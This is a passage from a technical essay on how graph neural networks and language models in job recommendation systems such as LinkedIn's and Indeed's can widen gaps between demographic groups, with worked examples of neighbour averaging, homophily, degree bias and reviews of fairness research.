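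The study describes the gaps as discrimination against rural candidates and companies, but its figures don't support a claim that strong. The vacancy gap compares recommendations with all vacancies in the data, including those that suited none of the candidates being tested. If those candidates were better matched to urban jobs, a perfect recommender would show a gap too. The study also gives only one figure per model, with no margin of error, so small differences between the models may be noise. The Zhaopin data lacked the locations needed to repeat the comparison, and the study did not look at sex or race.

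### Language models and graph models since 2025

Much of the industry's recent effort has gone into language models, which read profiles and job advertisements directly. LinkedIn began by combining language models with GNNs. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* describes its system, STAR, in which a 7-billion-parameter language model turns each profile, CV and job description into an embedding. The GNN uses these embeddings as its starting values and then passes messages as before. In A/B tests, STAR increased job applications by 1.5% and the number of recruiters' messages that candidates accepted by 3.0%.

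The engineers kept the graph partly because its embeddings were smaller and slowed the job recommendation model less. Each graph embedding contained 200 numbers, compared with 4,096 for each text embedding. Adding the graph embeddings directly to the model increased the typical response time by 0.5%, compared with 5.3% for the text embeddings. Text embeddings also miss the relationships between people and jobs.

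STAR's graph, built from six months of activity, has 763 million nodes and 12.3 billion edges. The nodes include 596,000 recruiters and 6 million hiring projects. Edges to recruiters and their projects make up about 7% of the total, while recruiter interactions made up about 0.4% of the edges in LinkSAGE. The two graphs define their edges differently, so the comparison is rough, but STAR has far more data on recruiters' past behaviour to learn from than LinkSAGE did.

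Unlike LinkSAGE, STAR comes with a fairness check by gender. The engineers compared the model's AUC across groups. AUC is the probability that the model scores a job someone applied for above one that person skipped or dismissed. They found it "similar" for women and men seeking work urgently, and within an acceptable range for every group they examined, but gave no figures. Equal AUC would show that the model predicts women's applications as well as men's, but not that the two groups see equally good jobs. If women in the data applied mostly for lower-paid jobs and men for higher-paid ones, a model could predict both groups' applications perfectly and still recommend lower-paid jobs to women.

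Graph models were still spreading at LinkedIn in 2025. *Large Scalable Cross-Domain Graph Neural Networks for Personalized Notification at LinkedIn* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a deployed system that recalculates members' embeddings daily from a graph of 8.6 billion nodes and more than 100 billion edges. The system increased clicks on notifications by 0.62%. But in the same year, LinkedIn replaced standardised features in its job recommendation models with language-model embeddings, according to ZenML's *JUDE* (2025), a summary of the company's own account. Qualified applications rose by 2.07%, about as much as LinkSAGE had achieved. *LANTERN* (2025) describes smaller language models that LinkedIn developed to assess how well a person fits a job and explain why.

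Search has since moved further from graphs. Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Search At LinkedIn*, report that language models now find and rank the results when members search for jobs or people. The previous ranking model included a GNN. A language model given only the search query and the job predicted clicks less well than the previous model, with an AUC of 0.607 against 0.649. It was still slightly behind after the engineers added the member's profile, and it overtook the previous model only when they also added a list of jobs the member had recently interacted with. The final version reached 0.677. Profile text was apparently not enough to replace what the previous model had learned from members' behaviour.

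The same shift has reached LinkedIn's feed, which matters less for hiring. PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU powered ranking* (2026) reports that language models replaced several separate systems for finding posts. *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that a newer model matches posts to members by factors such as job title, company, seniority and education. Several of these factors were nodes in the job graph, but the model now receives them as text.

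Indeed, another large job site, has a model that uses the sequence of a user's actions instead of a graph. Ma, Lopes and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Distilling Long-Tail User Behavior into Scalable Embeddings for Job Search*. The model takes up to 256 past actions in order, such as viewing, clicking on or applying for jobs, and condenses them into an embedding. Adding the embedding raised the application rate by 2.0% for homepage recommendations and 5.2% for emailed ones. It also raised the rate at which employers accepted recommended candidates by 1.6%. Ma and colleagues mention graph methods only as a possible extension.

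GNNs therefore remain relevant, but a job platform in 2026 does not necessarily use one. Published work indicates that LinkedIn's job search no longer uses its GNN-based ranker. It is less clear whether LinkedIn still uses graph embeddings to suggest jobs without a search. STAR used a graph for these suggestions in 2025, and neither the search paper nor the summary of JUDE establishes that the embeddings have been retired.

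Dropping the GNN would not necessarily remove the group patterns. Past applications shape Indeed's embeddings without message passing, and a club, school or career break on a CV can reveal a person's sex or ethnicity. LinkedIn's new people search still uses the social network as an explicit input. When Borisyuk and colleagues added features such as the number of shared connections and the distance between two members in the network, the AUC for predicting who would send a connection request rose from 0.83 to 0.91.

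## How averaging over neighbours widens a gap between groups

Other models can pick up group patterns too, but message passing is specific to GNNs. It can turn a small difference between two groups into a large difference in who gets recommended, even if the model has no information about group membership.

### A worked example

Suppose a platform scores everyone's management experience based on their profile. Men average 52.5 points and women 47.5. Within each sex, the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10, so the two groups overlap heavily. If the platform recommends everyone who scores above 50 for a supervisor's job, it recommends about 60% of men and 40% of women.

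Now suppose it first replaces each person's score with the average score of their 25 neighbours in the graph, 20 of whom share their sex. A typical man's neighbours average (20 × 52.5 + 5 × 47.5) / 25 = 51.5, and a typical woman's average 48.5. The gap between the groups shrinks from 5 points to 3, but the differences between individuals shrink even more, because high and low scores largely cancel out in an average. If the 25 scores vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of only 10 / √25 = 2.

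| | Own score | Neighbours' average |
|---|---|---|
| Men's mean | 52.5 | 51.5 |
| Women's mean | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| Gap between the means | 5 | 3 |
| Standard deviation within each sex | 10 | 2 |
| Relative gap (gap ÷ standard deviation) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Men above 50 | 60% | 77% |
| Women above 50 | 40% | 23% |

The demographic parity gap grows from 20 percentage points to 55.

Most GNN layers also include the person's own value, but this makes little difference when there are 25 neighbours. Suppose Ana, the warehouse supervisor, scores 60, which is better than 77% of men, and Ben scores 40, which is worse than 89% of men. If their neighbours are typical and the layer averages all 26 scores equally, Ana ends up with 48.9 and Ben with 51.1, so the platform recommends Ben and not Ana. Some GNNs, though not the simplest kind, can learn to give a person's own features more weight than this.

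### When the gap grows and when it disappears

Let D be the gap between the two groups' means, s the standard deviation within each group, d the number of neighbours each person has, and p the share of those neighbours from the person's own group. After averaging, the first group's mean is p times its old mean plus (1 − p) times the other group's old mean. The second group's is the mirror image. Subtracting one from the other gives

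new gap between means = (2p − 1) × D

If neighbours vary independently, the new standard deviation is s / √d, so

new relative gap = (2p − 1) × √d × (D / s)

In the example, this is 0.6 × 5 × 0.5 = 1.5. The relative gap grows whenever (2p − 1) × √d is greater than 1, so less homophily is needed when people have more neighbours. With 4 neighbours, the gap grows if more than 75% of them come from the person's own group. With 25 neighbours the threshold is 60%, and with 100 it is 55%.

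If half of everyone's neighbours come from each group, 2p − 1 is zero and the gap disappears. The platform in the example would then recommend half of the men and half of the women. If p is below one half, the gap reverses. For example, if only 5 of each person's 25 neighbours were of the same sex, the women's average would be 51.5 and the men's 48.5, and the platform would recommend 77% of women.

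When the groups differ in size, they usually also differ in their share of same-group neighbours, and the multiplier becomes p₁ + p₂ − 1. Under random mixing in a population split 70 to 30, this is 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0, so averaging removes the gap even though 70% of the majority's neighbours belong to their own group. The gap persists only when homophily exceeds what chance would produce. The multiplier equals the sum of the two groups' h, the measure of homophily introduced earlier. For the referral rates of 90% and 60% in the invented hiring example, it is 0.5, the same number that multiplied the minority's previous share of jobs in each round.

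The assumption that neighbours vary independently matters a great deal. Ana's neighbours may work for the same employer or have taken the same training course, in which case their scores tend to be high or low together and cancel out less. If any two neighbours' scores have a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the average is

s × √((1 + (d − 1) × r) / d)

If neighbours' scores have a correlation of r = 0.1, the standard deviation in the example falls only to 3.7, the relative gap rises to 0.81 instead of 1.5, and the platform recommends 66% of men and 34% of women. With r = 1/3, averaging leaves the relative gap at 0.5. Correlated neighbours are also likely to resemble Ana, so their average keeps more information about her. People who share an employer or a job title probably have similar scores, so the gap between 77% and 23% is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

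### Scores and shortlists

Averaging made the raw gap smaller and the relative gap larger, and which one matters depends on how the platform uses the result. If the platform predicted salaries by multiplying the score by a fixed amount, the gap between men's and women's predicted salaries would fall by 40%. For numerical predictions like this, Kariotakis and Konar prove that the gap between groups cannot exceed the distance between their mean embeddings times the size of the model's weights, regardless of the spread within each group. But the relative gap is a better guide when a platform ranks people or applies a cut-off, because it then uses only who is ahead of whom.

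Kariotakis and Konar also derive a limit for yes-or-no predictions, which depends on both the distance between the group means and the spread within each group. Averaging reduces both, so it lowers the limit for a model with fixed weights. This need not contradict the worked example, because training sets the weights and can choose larger ones that make up for the smaller inputs.

Averaging can separate suitable from unsuitable candidates in the same way, which is why label homophily makes GNNs accurate. *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification* (2021) proves a result of this kind for two classes with randomly generated features and edges, provided the graph has enough edges and the classes are clearly homophilic. After one round of averaging, a linear model can separate classes whose means are closer together than it could without averaging, by a factor of roughly the square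 root of the average number of neighbours. With 25 neighbours, the means can be about five times closer.

### More than one layer

A second layer averages the averages. In the example, it multiplies the gap between the means by 0.6 again, reducing it from 3 points to 1.8. The spread falls less when people's neighbourhoods overlap more. If Ana's neighbours share no neighbours except Ana, the second layer draws on 600 new people, the standard deviation falls to 0.56, and the relative gap reaches 3.2. The platform would then recommend 95% of men and 5% of women. But in real networks, contacts of contacts overlap heavily. If two steps reached only 100 different people, with equal weight on each, the standard deviation would be 1 and the relative gap 1.8.

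Homophily also weakens with distance. In the example, 80% of one-step paths end at someone of the same sex, but only 68% of two-step paths and 56% of four-step paths do. *Limits of message passing for node classification* (2025) shows that a multi-layer GNN's ability to pick up a signal depends on this higher-order homophily. The paper studies the classes a model predicts, but the same arithmetic applies to sex. In a heterophilous network where only 20% of each person's neighbours are of the same sex, 68% of two-step paths still end at someone of the same sex, because most steps lead to the other sex and two such steps lead back. A two-layer model could therefore restore a group pattern in such a network.

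Over many layers, everyone's values converge and the raw gap shrinks, but some patterns in the data fade more slowly than others. According to *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026), bias lasts longest when the slowest-fading patterns are closely correlated with the sensitive attribute. In the worked example, each layer preserves 60% of the difference between men and women, while random differences between individuals fade faster, so sex accounts for a growing share of the differences that remain. In a network divided mainly by city, differences between cities would last longest.

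Some models prevent this convergence by mixing part of each person's starting value back in at every round. APPNP, which Kariotakis and Konar build on, works this way. If the starting value had a weight of 10%, the raw gap in the example would settle at about 1.1 points instead of fading to zero. In a network with little overlap, the relative gap would settle at about 1.0, which is lower than after one ordinary layer but still twice its initial size.

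So far the layers have used plain averages, but many GNNs use a normalised adjacency matrix. An adjacency matrix, A, is a table with a 1 for each pair of connected nodes and a 0 for every other pair. Models add a 1 for each node's connection to itself and then scale the entries. Leaving out the nonlinear steps between layers, *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* writes the output of a model with L layers as

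Z ≈ Ã^L X W

where X holds everyone's features, W the learned weights and Ã the scaled matrix. A plain average would give each of a person's neighbours the weight 1 / (d + 1). In Ã, the weight between persons i and j is 1 / √((dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1)), so it depends on the degrees of both.

If everyone has the same number of neighbours, the two methods give the same result. Otherwise, the weights in Ã need not add up to 1. For a person with 3 neighbours who each have 8, they add up to 1/4 + 3 × 1/6 = 0.75. For a person with 8 neighbours who each have 3, they add up to 1/9 + 8 × 1/6 = 1.44. If everyone had a score of 50, the first person would get 37.5 and the second 72.2. A group with fewer connections can therefore receive lower values even when its members have the same features as everyone else. Someone with 15% fewer connections than a colleague, and equally well-connected neighbours, would get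 a value about 8% lower. One version of LinkedIn's job graph model avoids this particular problem because it weights all sampled neighbours equally.

### What the proofs assume

The closest published result to the formula above is a theorem by Jiang and colleagues. They measure bias as an upper limit on how much people's features could reveal about their group, because the exact amount is too hard to calculate. They show that one round of averaging increases this measure if the square of the mean-gap multiplier, times the number of connections, is greater than 1. For groups of equal size, that is approximately (2p − 1)² × d > 1, the same threshold as before, with each person counted among their own neighbours. The proof assumes that features are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups and that connections form independently.

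A tendency to connect within groups makes message passing more biased only if it is strong enough. Jiang and colleagues present this as a correction to the common belief that any such tendency does so. They also find that bias increases more easily in larger, denser and more evenly split networks. Size matters because density is held fixed, so each person in a larger network has more connections. Doubling a platform's membership without changing how many contacts people have would therefore have little effect on bias. Simulations with up to 10,000 people generally agreed with the theorem, and the demographic parity gap increased more at higher levels of homophily.

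Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *BeMap*, prove that each round of message passing multiplies the average squared distance between people and the centre of their own group by the average of 1/d, and conclude that message passing amplifies bias. This matches the shrinking spread in the worked example, where 1/25 of the variance remains. But the proof treats the groups' centres as fixed, on the grounds that the weights in an average add up to 1. Neighbours from the other group still pull the centres together, multiplying the gap between them by 2p − 1, so the centres stay fixed only if nobody has such neighbours. The proof also assumes that every pair of people is equally likely to be connected, which rules out homophily, and without homophily averaging would remove most of the gap. The paper's second result, that balanced neighbourhoods give both groups the same centre, fits the formula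 better than the first.

These theorems are about classifying people, whereas recommending a job or a contact is link prediction. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* notes that the connection between a network's structure and the fairness of such predictions has received little formal study. Kariotakis and Konar prove an upper bound on the difference between the average predicted scores of same-group and cross-group pairs, but the bound does not show when averaging makes that difference larger.

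### The same model with and without edges

A direct test is to train a GNN and an ordinary neural network on the same people and compare the results. Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024) did this on six commonly used datasets in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*. The ordinary network was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which ignores edges, and the GNN was a graph convolutional network (GCN), which uses the normalised average described above. The table gives demographic parity gaps in percentage points.

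| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Gap, MLP | Gap, GCN | Accuracy, MLP | Accuracy, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit customers | Sex | 7.3 | 36.7 | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| Defendants on bail | Race | 0.8 | 7.4 | 88.1% | 84.5% |
| Credit card users | Age | 2.3 | 11.5 | 76.9% | 73.6% |
| Pokec-z (social network) | Region | 2.8 | 4.8 | 65.2% | 69.4% |
| Pokec-n (social network) | Region | 6.6 | 7.8 | 67.4% | 70.2% |
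| NBA players | Nationality | 4.0 | 2.0 | 67.3% | 72.0% |

The gap was larger with edges in five of the six datasets, but the three largest increases are weak evidence about social networks. Like the German graph described earlier, the bail and credit card graphs link people with similar records, so the edges add little information beyond the features. *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (2023) gives the same explanation for why an MLP does well on two of them. It also reports that the bail graph links defendants partly by demographic similarity, which builds the group pattern into the edges. In these three datasets, the GCN was less fair and hardly ever more accurate. This result is still a useful warning for job platforms, because LinkedIn also adds artificial edges between members with similar profiles.

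The two Pokec datasets record real friendships, about 95% of them between people from the same region. Pokec-z users have about 18 connections each, so for groups of equal size the formula predicts that the relative gap will grow by a factor of about 0.9 × √18 = 3.8. The parity gap, which is roughly proportional to the relative gap when both are small, grew by a factor of only 1.7. On Pokec-n it grew by a factor of 1.2, against a prediction of about 3.5. Friends from the same region probably resemble one another in many other ways, which weakens the effect. A trained model also weights dozens of features by how well they predict a user's field of work, and many of those features may differ little between regions.

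Among the NBA players, the parity gap fell from 4.0 to 2.0, but the equal opportunity gap rose from 0.8 to 3.3. With only 403 players, either change could easily be noise.

Other researchers' results on the same datasets are more consistent in direction than in size. Jiang and colleagues compared an MLP with four kinds of GNN. On Pokec-z, the MLP's gap was 1.6 points and the GNNs' gaps were between 2.4 and 4.8. On Pokec-n, the MLP's gap was 1.5 points and the GNNs' were between 2.0 and 3.7. On the NBA data, the MLP's gap was 22.4 points, more than five times what Qian and colleagues found, and the GNNs' gaps were between 20.1 and 26.5. Training choices can affect the gap as much as the edges do. When Qian and colleagues trained one fairness-oriented GNN on the German data and varied only the rule for choosing which version of the model to keep, the gap ranged from 2.6 to 8.2 points.

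The type of GNN matters too. A GCN mixes a person's own features into the average, while GraphSAGE, the type LinkedIn used for its job graph, keeps them separate from the summary of the neighbours. Loveland and colleagues found that the average parity gap on Pokec-n was 6 points for models that mix the two and 1 point for models that mostly keep them apart. Lin and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent difference. The gaps were 8.9 points for GCN and 7.1 for GraphSAGE on Pokec-z, 17.9 and 13.8 for credit card users, and 4.0 and 7.8 for NBA players. Keeping a person's own features separate may help, but none of these datasets is about hiring, and the evidence is too inconsistent to assume that LinkedIn's choice of model protected its members.

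### An applicant network with missing data

Message passing can also create a difference between groups that have identical features. *On the Discrimination Risk of Mean Aggregation Feature Imputation in Graphs* (Subramonian, Chang and Sun, 2022) illustrates this with six job applicants, three disabled and three not, who all have five years of work experience. Edges connect applicants with similar past jobs. Within each group, everyone is connected to everyone else, but only one edge joins the two groups.

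The screening system has data on years of experience for the able-bodied applicants but not for the disabled ones. It fills in the missing values with Feature Propagation, which repeatedly recalculates each missing value from the neighbours' values and leaves the known ones unchanged. The disabled applicant with a connection to the able-bodied group correctly gets 5 years, while the other two get 4.33.

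Subramonian and colleagues attribute this to the missing data and the structure of the network, but the exact shortfall comes from the symmetric weights in the normalised adjacency matrix. If each applicant's connection to themselves counts as an edge, the two applicants who link the groups have 4 edges and everyone else has 3. At each step, an applicant with 3 edges gets 1/3 of their own current value, 1/3 of the value of the other applicant with 3 edges, and 1/√(3 × 4) of the linking applicant's 5 years. The values stop changing at 4.33, because

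4.33/3 + 4.33/3 + 5/√12 = 4.33

In this network, the method fills in each missing value in proportion to the square root of the applicant's number of edges, which gives 5 × √(3/4) = 4.33. Plain averaging would converge to 5 for everyone.

The eight-month shortfall therefore comes from having fewer edges, not from disability itself. If the able-bodied applicants' experience had been missing instead, two of them would have ended up with 4.33 years. An applicant with missing data and eight neighbours could end up with 7.5 years. The error becomes a group disparity when one group has both fewer connections and more missing data. Subramonian and colleagues argue that missing data is more common in marginalised groups, whose members may be reluctant to share information and whom data collectors often overlook.

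They call the resulting difference between groups the discrimination risk. For each feature, it takes the absolute difference between the two groups' averages, and the risk is the largest of these:

discrimination risk = max over features of |mean in group Q − mean in group R|

In the applicant network, the disabled group's average is (5 + 4.33 + 4.33) / 3 = 4.55 years, so the discrimination risk is 0.45, whereas with the true data it would be zero. A model that learned to reject people with less experience could then reject disabled applicants because of a difference in experience that is not in the true data.

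As a measure of fairness, discrimination risk has two weaknesses. It depends on the units, since 0.45 years becomes 5.4 if the system counts in months, and it ignores the spread within each group. In the management example, averaging reduces the discrimination risk from 5 to 3, but the difference in recommendation rates almost triples. Similarly, in Subramonian and colleagues' simulations, Feature Propagation produced a lower average risk than filling in the overall mean (0.028 against 0.051), but a linear model trained on the completed data identified people's group about equally well (81% against 82% of the time).

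The paper's first theorem partly addresses this problem by including the spread. For normally distributed features, it gives lower and upper bounds on how much a model's predictions can differ between groups, based on the discrimination risk and the variance of the features. Only the upper bound can hold for every model, because a model that rejects everyone treats the groups identically whatever their features. A high discrimination risk therefore makes unfair predictions possible but doesn't guarantee them.

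A second theorem gives a limit on how quickly repeated averaging can reduce the risk. The limit depends on a coefficient that is higher when there are few edges between groups. If the method updates everyone's value and both groups have the same share of same-group neighbours, this coefficient equals the absolute value of 2p − 1, the multiplier from the worked example. In simulated networks, the coefficient and the measured risk generally rose together. In real credit data, the effect on predictions was much harder to find. After ordinary Feature Propagation on the German data, a GCN had a parity gap of less than 1 point. Even with no data missing, the researchers could not reproduce the unfairness that earlier work had reported.

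### Why deleting the sensitive attribute does not help

None of these calculations uses anyone's sex, race or disability. The model uses scores and edges, and the group means only describe the result. Deleting a column for sex would not change any number in the management example.

Averaging can make people's sex easier to guess. In that example, guessing "man" for every score above 50 and "woman" for every score below it would be right 60% of the time before averaging and 77% afterwards. The correlation between sex and score rises from 0.24 to 0.60. A feature that looked harmless when the engineers checked the raw data can therefore become a good proxy for sex inside the model.

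*Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in the German credit data. A disparity remained after the customer's sex was hidden, and one feature that was originally almost unrelated to sex became highly correlated with it after a few rounds of averaging. Hiding the four features most correlated with sex reduced a GCN's parity gap from 35.2 to 11.4 points, and choosing the four by their correlation after averaging reduced it to 8.3. For credit card users, where age was the sensitive attribute, hiding four features reduced the gap only from 12.9 to 12.0 points.

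Lin and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's embeddings reveal the group. They trained an MLP and a GCN, identical in design except for message passing, on Pokec-z without users' region as an input. They then froze each model's first layer and trained a simple classifier to predict region from that layer's output. The classifier assigned everyone to the larger region when it used the MLP's embeddings, which suggests they contained almost no usable information about region. It was much better at recognising people from the smaller region whose friends were mostly from there too when it used the GCN's embeddings.

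An embedding that reveals someone's group does not necessarily put them at a disadvantage, because the final part of the model might not use that information. Using it can improve the model's predictions if past outcomes differed between groups. But Loveland and colleagues found disparities even in simulated networks where group and outcome were unrelated. When they reduced how strongly the features reflected the group to a quarter of full strength, the parity gap of models that mix a person's own features with their neighbours' mostly stayed the same or fell by only a couple of percentage points.

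Averaging multiplies an existing difference between groups, D, so if D is zero, the result is zero. Deleting the sensitive attribute would be enough to prevent a gap if the remaining features had the same distribution in both groups, the groups had similar patterns of connections, and the model did not learn embeddings from the edges. On a job platform, job titles alone would usually break the first condition.

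## Why people with few or unusual connections get worse results

Two groups can have the same average score and still get different results if the model makes more mistakes about one of them. How often a GNN makes mistakes about a person depends partly on that person's position in the network. The risk is higher for people who have few neighbours or whose neighbours are unlike them.

### An engineer whose contacts are not engineers

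Suppose a platform wants to identify engineers to show them engineering vacancies. It scores everyone's engineering experience from their profile. Engineers average 60 points and everyone else averages 40, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group. Everyone has ten contacts. A typical engineer has eight contacts who are engineers, and a typical non-engineer has two.

Clara is a qualified engineer who used to be a teacher, and only two of her ten contacts are engineers. Her contacts' scores average about (2 × 60 + 8 × 40) / 10 = 44, the same as for a typical non-engineer's contacts. If a GNN layer takes the plain average of her own score of 60 and her contacts' scores, she ends up with 45.5, below a cut-off of 50. Her own score would have to be above 110 for her to pass.

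A model that keeps a person's own score separate, as GraphSAGE does, could give that score more weight. But training favours the weights that work for most people, and for typical people the neighbours' average is the more reliable signal. If scores vary independently, the linear model that works best for typical people gives the neighbours' average six times the weight of the person's own score. With those weights, Clara would need a score above 86.

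| Information the model uses | Typical people classified correctly | People with contacts like Clara's classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Own score only | 84% | 84% |
| Plain average of own and neighbours' scores | 98% | 7% |
| Own score and neighbours' average, weighted separately | 98% | 11% |

If 5% of people had contacts like Clara's, the last model would still classify 94% of people correctly, so it would look like a clear improvement on using profiles alone. It would also make the opposite mistake, showing engineering jobs 89% of the time to a non-engineer with eight engineers among ten contacts.

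### Unlike neighbours or rare neighbourhoods

Clara's local homophily, here the share of her neighbours with the same label as her, is 0.2, while most people's is 0.8. Most of her neighbours have a different label from hers, and the training data contain few people with such low local homophily. In *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*, Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) tried to find out which of these makes a node hard to classify. They trained six GNNs and an MLP (which ignores edges) on five datasets, none of them about hiring.

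The ogbn-arxiv dataset is a citation network of about 169,000 scientific papers, and the task is to predict each paper's subject. For 18% of the papers, fewer than a quarter of their neighbours have the same subject. A GCN was 52 percentage points less accurate on these papers than on the test papers overall. The MLP was also less accurate on them, by 27 points, so they are harder to classify even without the graph. Adjusted for the mix of subjects, the gaps were 50 points for the GCN and 19 for the MLP, so about 30 points of the GCN's gap probably come from the graph.

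The rarity of a node's mix of neighbours mattered less than whether those neighbours shared its label. In a network of Amazon products where most neighbours have different labels, only 12% of products had mostly matching neighbours, yet the GCN's accuracy on them was 44 points above its average. Results were mixed in the other two networks where most neighbours have different labels. When Ness and colleagues rewired edges to give nodes more matching neighbours, accuracy rose even where such nodes were rare. Earlier studies had reported that nodes with matching neighbours could be hard to classify in these networks, but much of that difficulty came from the nodes' classes.

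The information needed to classify someone like Clara often survives message passing. Ness and colleagues froze the message-passing layers and retrained only the part of the model that follows them, giving more weight to the neighbourhood types the model handled badly. In 13 of the 17 cases with a statistically significant result, this achieved more than 70% of the improvement from retraining the whole model. The retraining usually made predictions for everyone else worse. The same would happen in Clara's example, since relying more on people's own scores means relying less on a signal that works for most of them. The researchers also used the true labels to sort the nodes, which a platform would not have, so it would have to guess whose neighbours are misleading.

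### Local homophily and fairness

An accuracy gap between neighbourhoods becomes a fairness problem if the neighbourhoods differ by sex or race. In simulated networks, Loveland and colleagues separately varied the share of a person's neighbours who had the same outcome as that person and the share who belonged to the same group. People in neighbourhoods dominated by one group often got less fair predictions, especially when the two shares were far apart. Clara would be in this position if most of her contacts were women and few were engineers.

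Loveland and Koutra (2024), in *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, studied what happens when people's local homophily differs from what was common in training. Their theorem uses a simple linear GNN and training data in which group and outcome always coincide, as if every man had been hired and every woman rejected. It then compares two new people with the same outcome but from different groups. The difference in the model's expected score for the correct outcome is

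gap = (k / n) × μₛ² / (μₗ² + μₛ²) × [1 + d(2h + 2α − 1)] / [1 + d(2h − 1)]

Here k / n is the share of the training data with the outcome in question, μₛ and μₗ measure how strongly the features reflect group and outcome, and d is the number of neighbours. The network's overall homophily is h, and α is how far the two people's local homophily is from h.

Loveland and Koutra's formula does not quite support their conclusion that the gap grows as α moves away from zero. Suppose people have 10 neighbours, h is 0.8, half the training data has each outcome, and the features reflect group and outcome equally. The gap is 0.25 for people with typical neighbourhoods, because the training data already tie group to outcome. It rises to 0.39 at a local homophily of 1, but falls to zero at 0.45 and reverses to −0.18 at 0.2. The formula also uses one number for both same-outcome and same-group neighbours,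 so it cannot describe someone whose contacts are mostly women but rarely engineers. The formula does show that a model can treat the groups differently in different parts of the network.

Loveland and Koutra built three benchmarks from real networks. They tested seven GNNs, four of them designed for fairness, first on people whose neighbourhoods resembled those in the training data and then on people whose neighbourhoods did not.

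| Benchmark | People | Prediction | Groups | Average change in parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolokers-Fair | 11,758 crowdworkers | Banned or not | English speakers and others | +8.6 points |
| Pokec-Fair | 69,949 social network users | Job, out of five | Women and men | +13.6 points |
| FB-Penn94-Fair | 7,016 students | Major, out of five | Women and men | −3.4 points |

The average increase was 6.3 points and the largest was 24. Loveland and Koutra calculated these figures after subtracting an MLP's parity gap from each GNN's, so some of the increases may reflect a change in the MLP's gap rather than worse treatment by the GNN. The 24-point increase was for a fairness-oriented GraphSAGE on Pokec-Fair, whose gap went from 70 points below the MLP's to 46 points below. In 11 of the 21 tests on unusual neighbourhoods, the GNN still had a smaller gap than the MLP. The parity gap also measures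 only who gets a prediction, not whether it is correct.

A second experiment rewired the same networks to control their homophily. In networks where most people had similar neighbours, the parity gap was on average 8.8 points larger for people with unlike neighbours. In networks where most people had unlike neighbours, the gap was 5.4 points smaller for people with similar ones. In both this experiment and the accuracy results of Ness and colleagues, being unusual did the most harm to people whose neighbours were unlike them.

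### Too few neighbours

Degree bias means that GNNs are less accurate for nodes with few edges. One cause is that an average of a few scores is noisy. If each of a typical engineer's contacts had an 80% chance of being an engineer, and the model used only the neighbours' average, the model would correctly classify about 83% of engineers with 4 contacts and 99% of those with 25. Extra contacts would not help Clara. If each of her contacts had only a 20% chance of being an engineer, the model would be right about 17% of the time with 4 contacts and 1% with 25, because averaging more contacts reduces the noise but still points to the wrong occupation.

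Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024), in *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, surveyed 38 papers on the problem and found explanations that were often untested and sometimes contradictory. Their own analysis starts from the margin, which is how far a node's score falls on the correct side of the boundary between two classes. If the average margin is positive, then

chance of misclassification ≤ 1 / (1 + R), where R = (average margin)² / (variance of the margin)

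For the typical engineers, this puts the error rate at no more than 53% with 4 contacts and 15% with 25. The actual rates are about 17% and 1%, so the limit is loose. Reducing the upper limit doesn't prove that the actual error rate falls, but well-connected nodes generally had lower errors in tests on six real networks where neighbours tend to share a label. They had no clear advantage in two other real networks, where neighbours tend to have different labels.

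The number of contacts is also an imperfect measure of how much information they provide. Subramonian and colleagues measure this with the probability that two random walks from the same node end at the same node. If Clara's contacts all lead back to the same few people, the walks often end at the same person, and a two-layer GNN learns less from her contacts than it would from contacts in separate circles.

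The normalised average in a GCN, described earlier, makes a node's values roughly proportional to the square root of its degree. Poorly connected nodes therefore end up closer to the decision boundary, but their values also vary less, by about the same factor, so their chance of crossing it barely changes. However, each training step can't change the predictions for these nodes as much. The limit on the change is also proportional to the square root of degree, so, other things equal, it is 2.5 times higher for someone with 25 contacts than for someone with 4. With enough training, the models caught up on poorly connected nodes, so this is mainly a problem when training stops early.

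Newer models have not removed degree bias. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 methods, including recent graph foundation models (large models trained for reuse on many graphs). Most were more accurate for the best-connected fifth of nodes than for the least-connected fifth, but the gap varied widely between datasets. For one foundation model, GFT, it was 14.6 points on a network of Wikipedia articles and 3.6 on a network of electronics products. A separate test trained models on well-connected nodes and evaluated them on poorly connected ones. On Amazon product ratings, GraphSAGE was almost 3 points more accurate for the poorly connected nodes.

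### Scores that rise with connections

Link prediction ranks people against one another, so the extra size that a GCN gives to the embeddings of well-connected people matters more. Subramonian, Sagun and Sun (2023), in *Networked Inequality*, show that if groups are nearly separate and well mixed internally, the expected score for two members of the same group is approximately

score(i, j) ≈ C × √(dᵢ × dⱼ)

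where dᵢ and dⱼ are the two people's numbers of connections within the group, and C is constant for the group. Repeated averaging makes the embeddings of everyone in the group point in almost the same direction, while the normalisation leaves each one with a length proportional to the square root of the person's degree. Multiplying two such embeddings gives the formula.

*Networked Inequality* illustrates this with an invented collaboration network in which men in computer science have 3 collaborators in the field on average and women have 1.25. For any recipient, a suggestion to work with someone who has 3 collaborators would score √(3 / 1.25) = 1.55 times as high as one to work with someone who has 1.25. Both potential collaborators are computer scientists, so a check that compares only same-field and cross-field suggestions would miss the difference.

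On ten real networks, the formula generally predicted a trained GCN's scores well, but it was less accurate for pairs with few connections or dissimilar features. For a GCN that uses plain averages, the theory predicts about the same score for every pair within a group, however many connections they have, but the theory's predictions matched the trained model's scores less well. On a citation network, scores differed between subgroups by 0.145 with the normalised average and 0.090 with the plain one. Overall accuracy, measured by AUC, was slightly higher with the normalised average (0.778 against 0.758).

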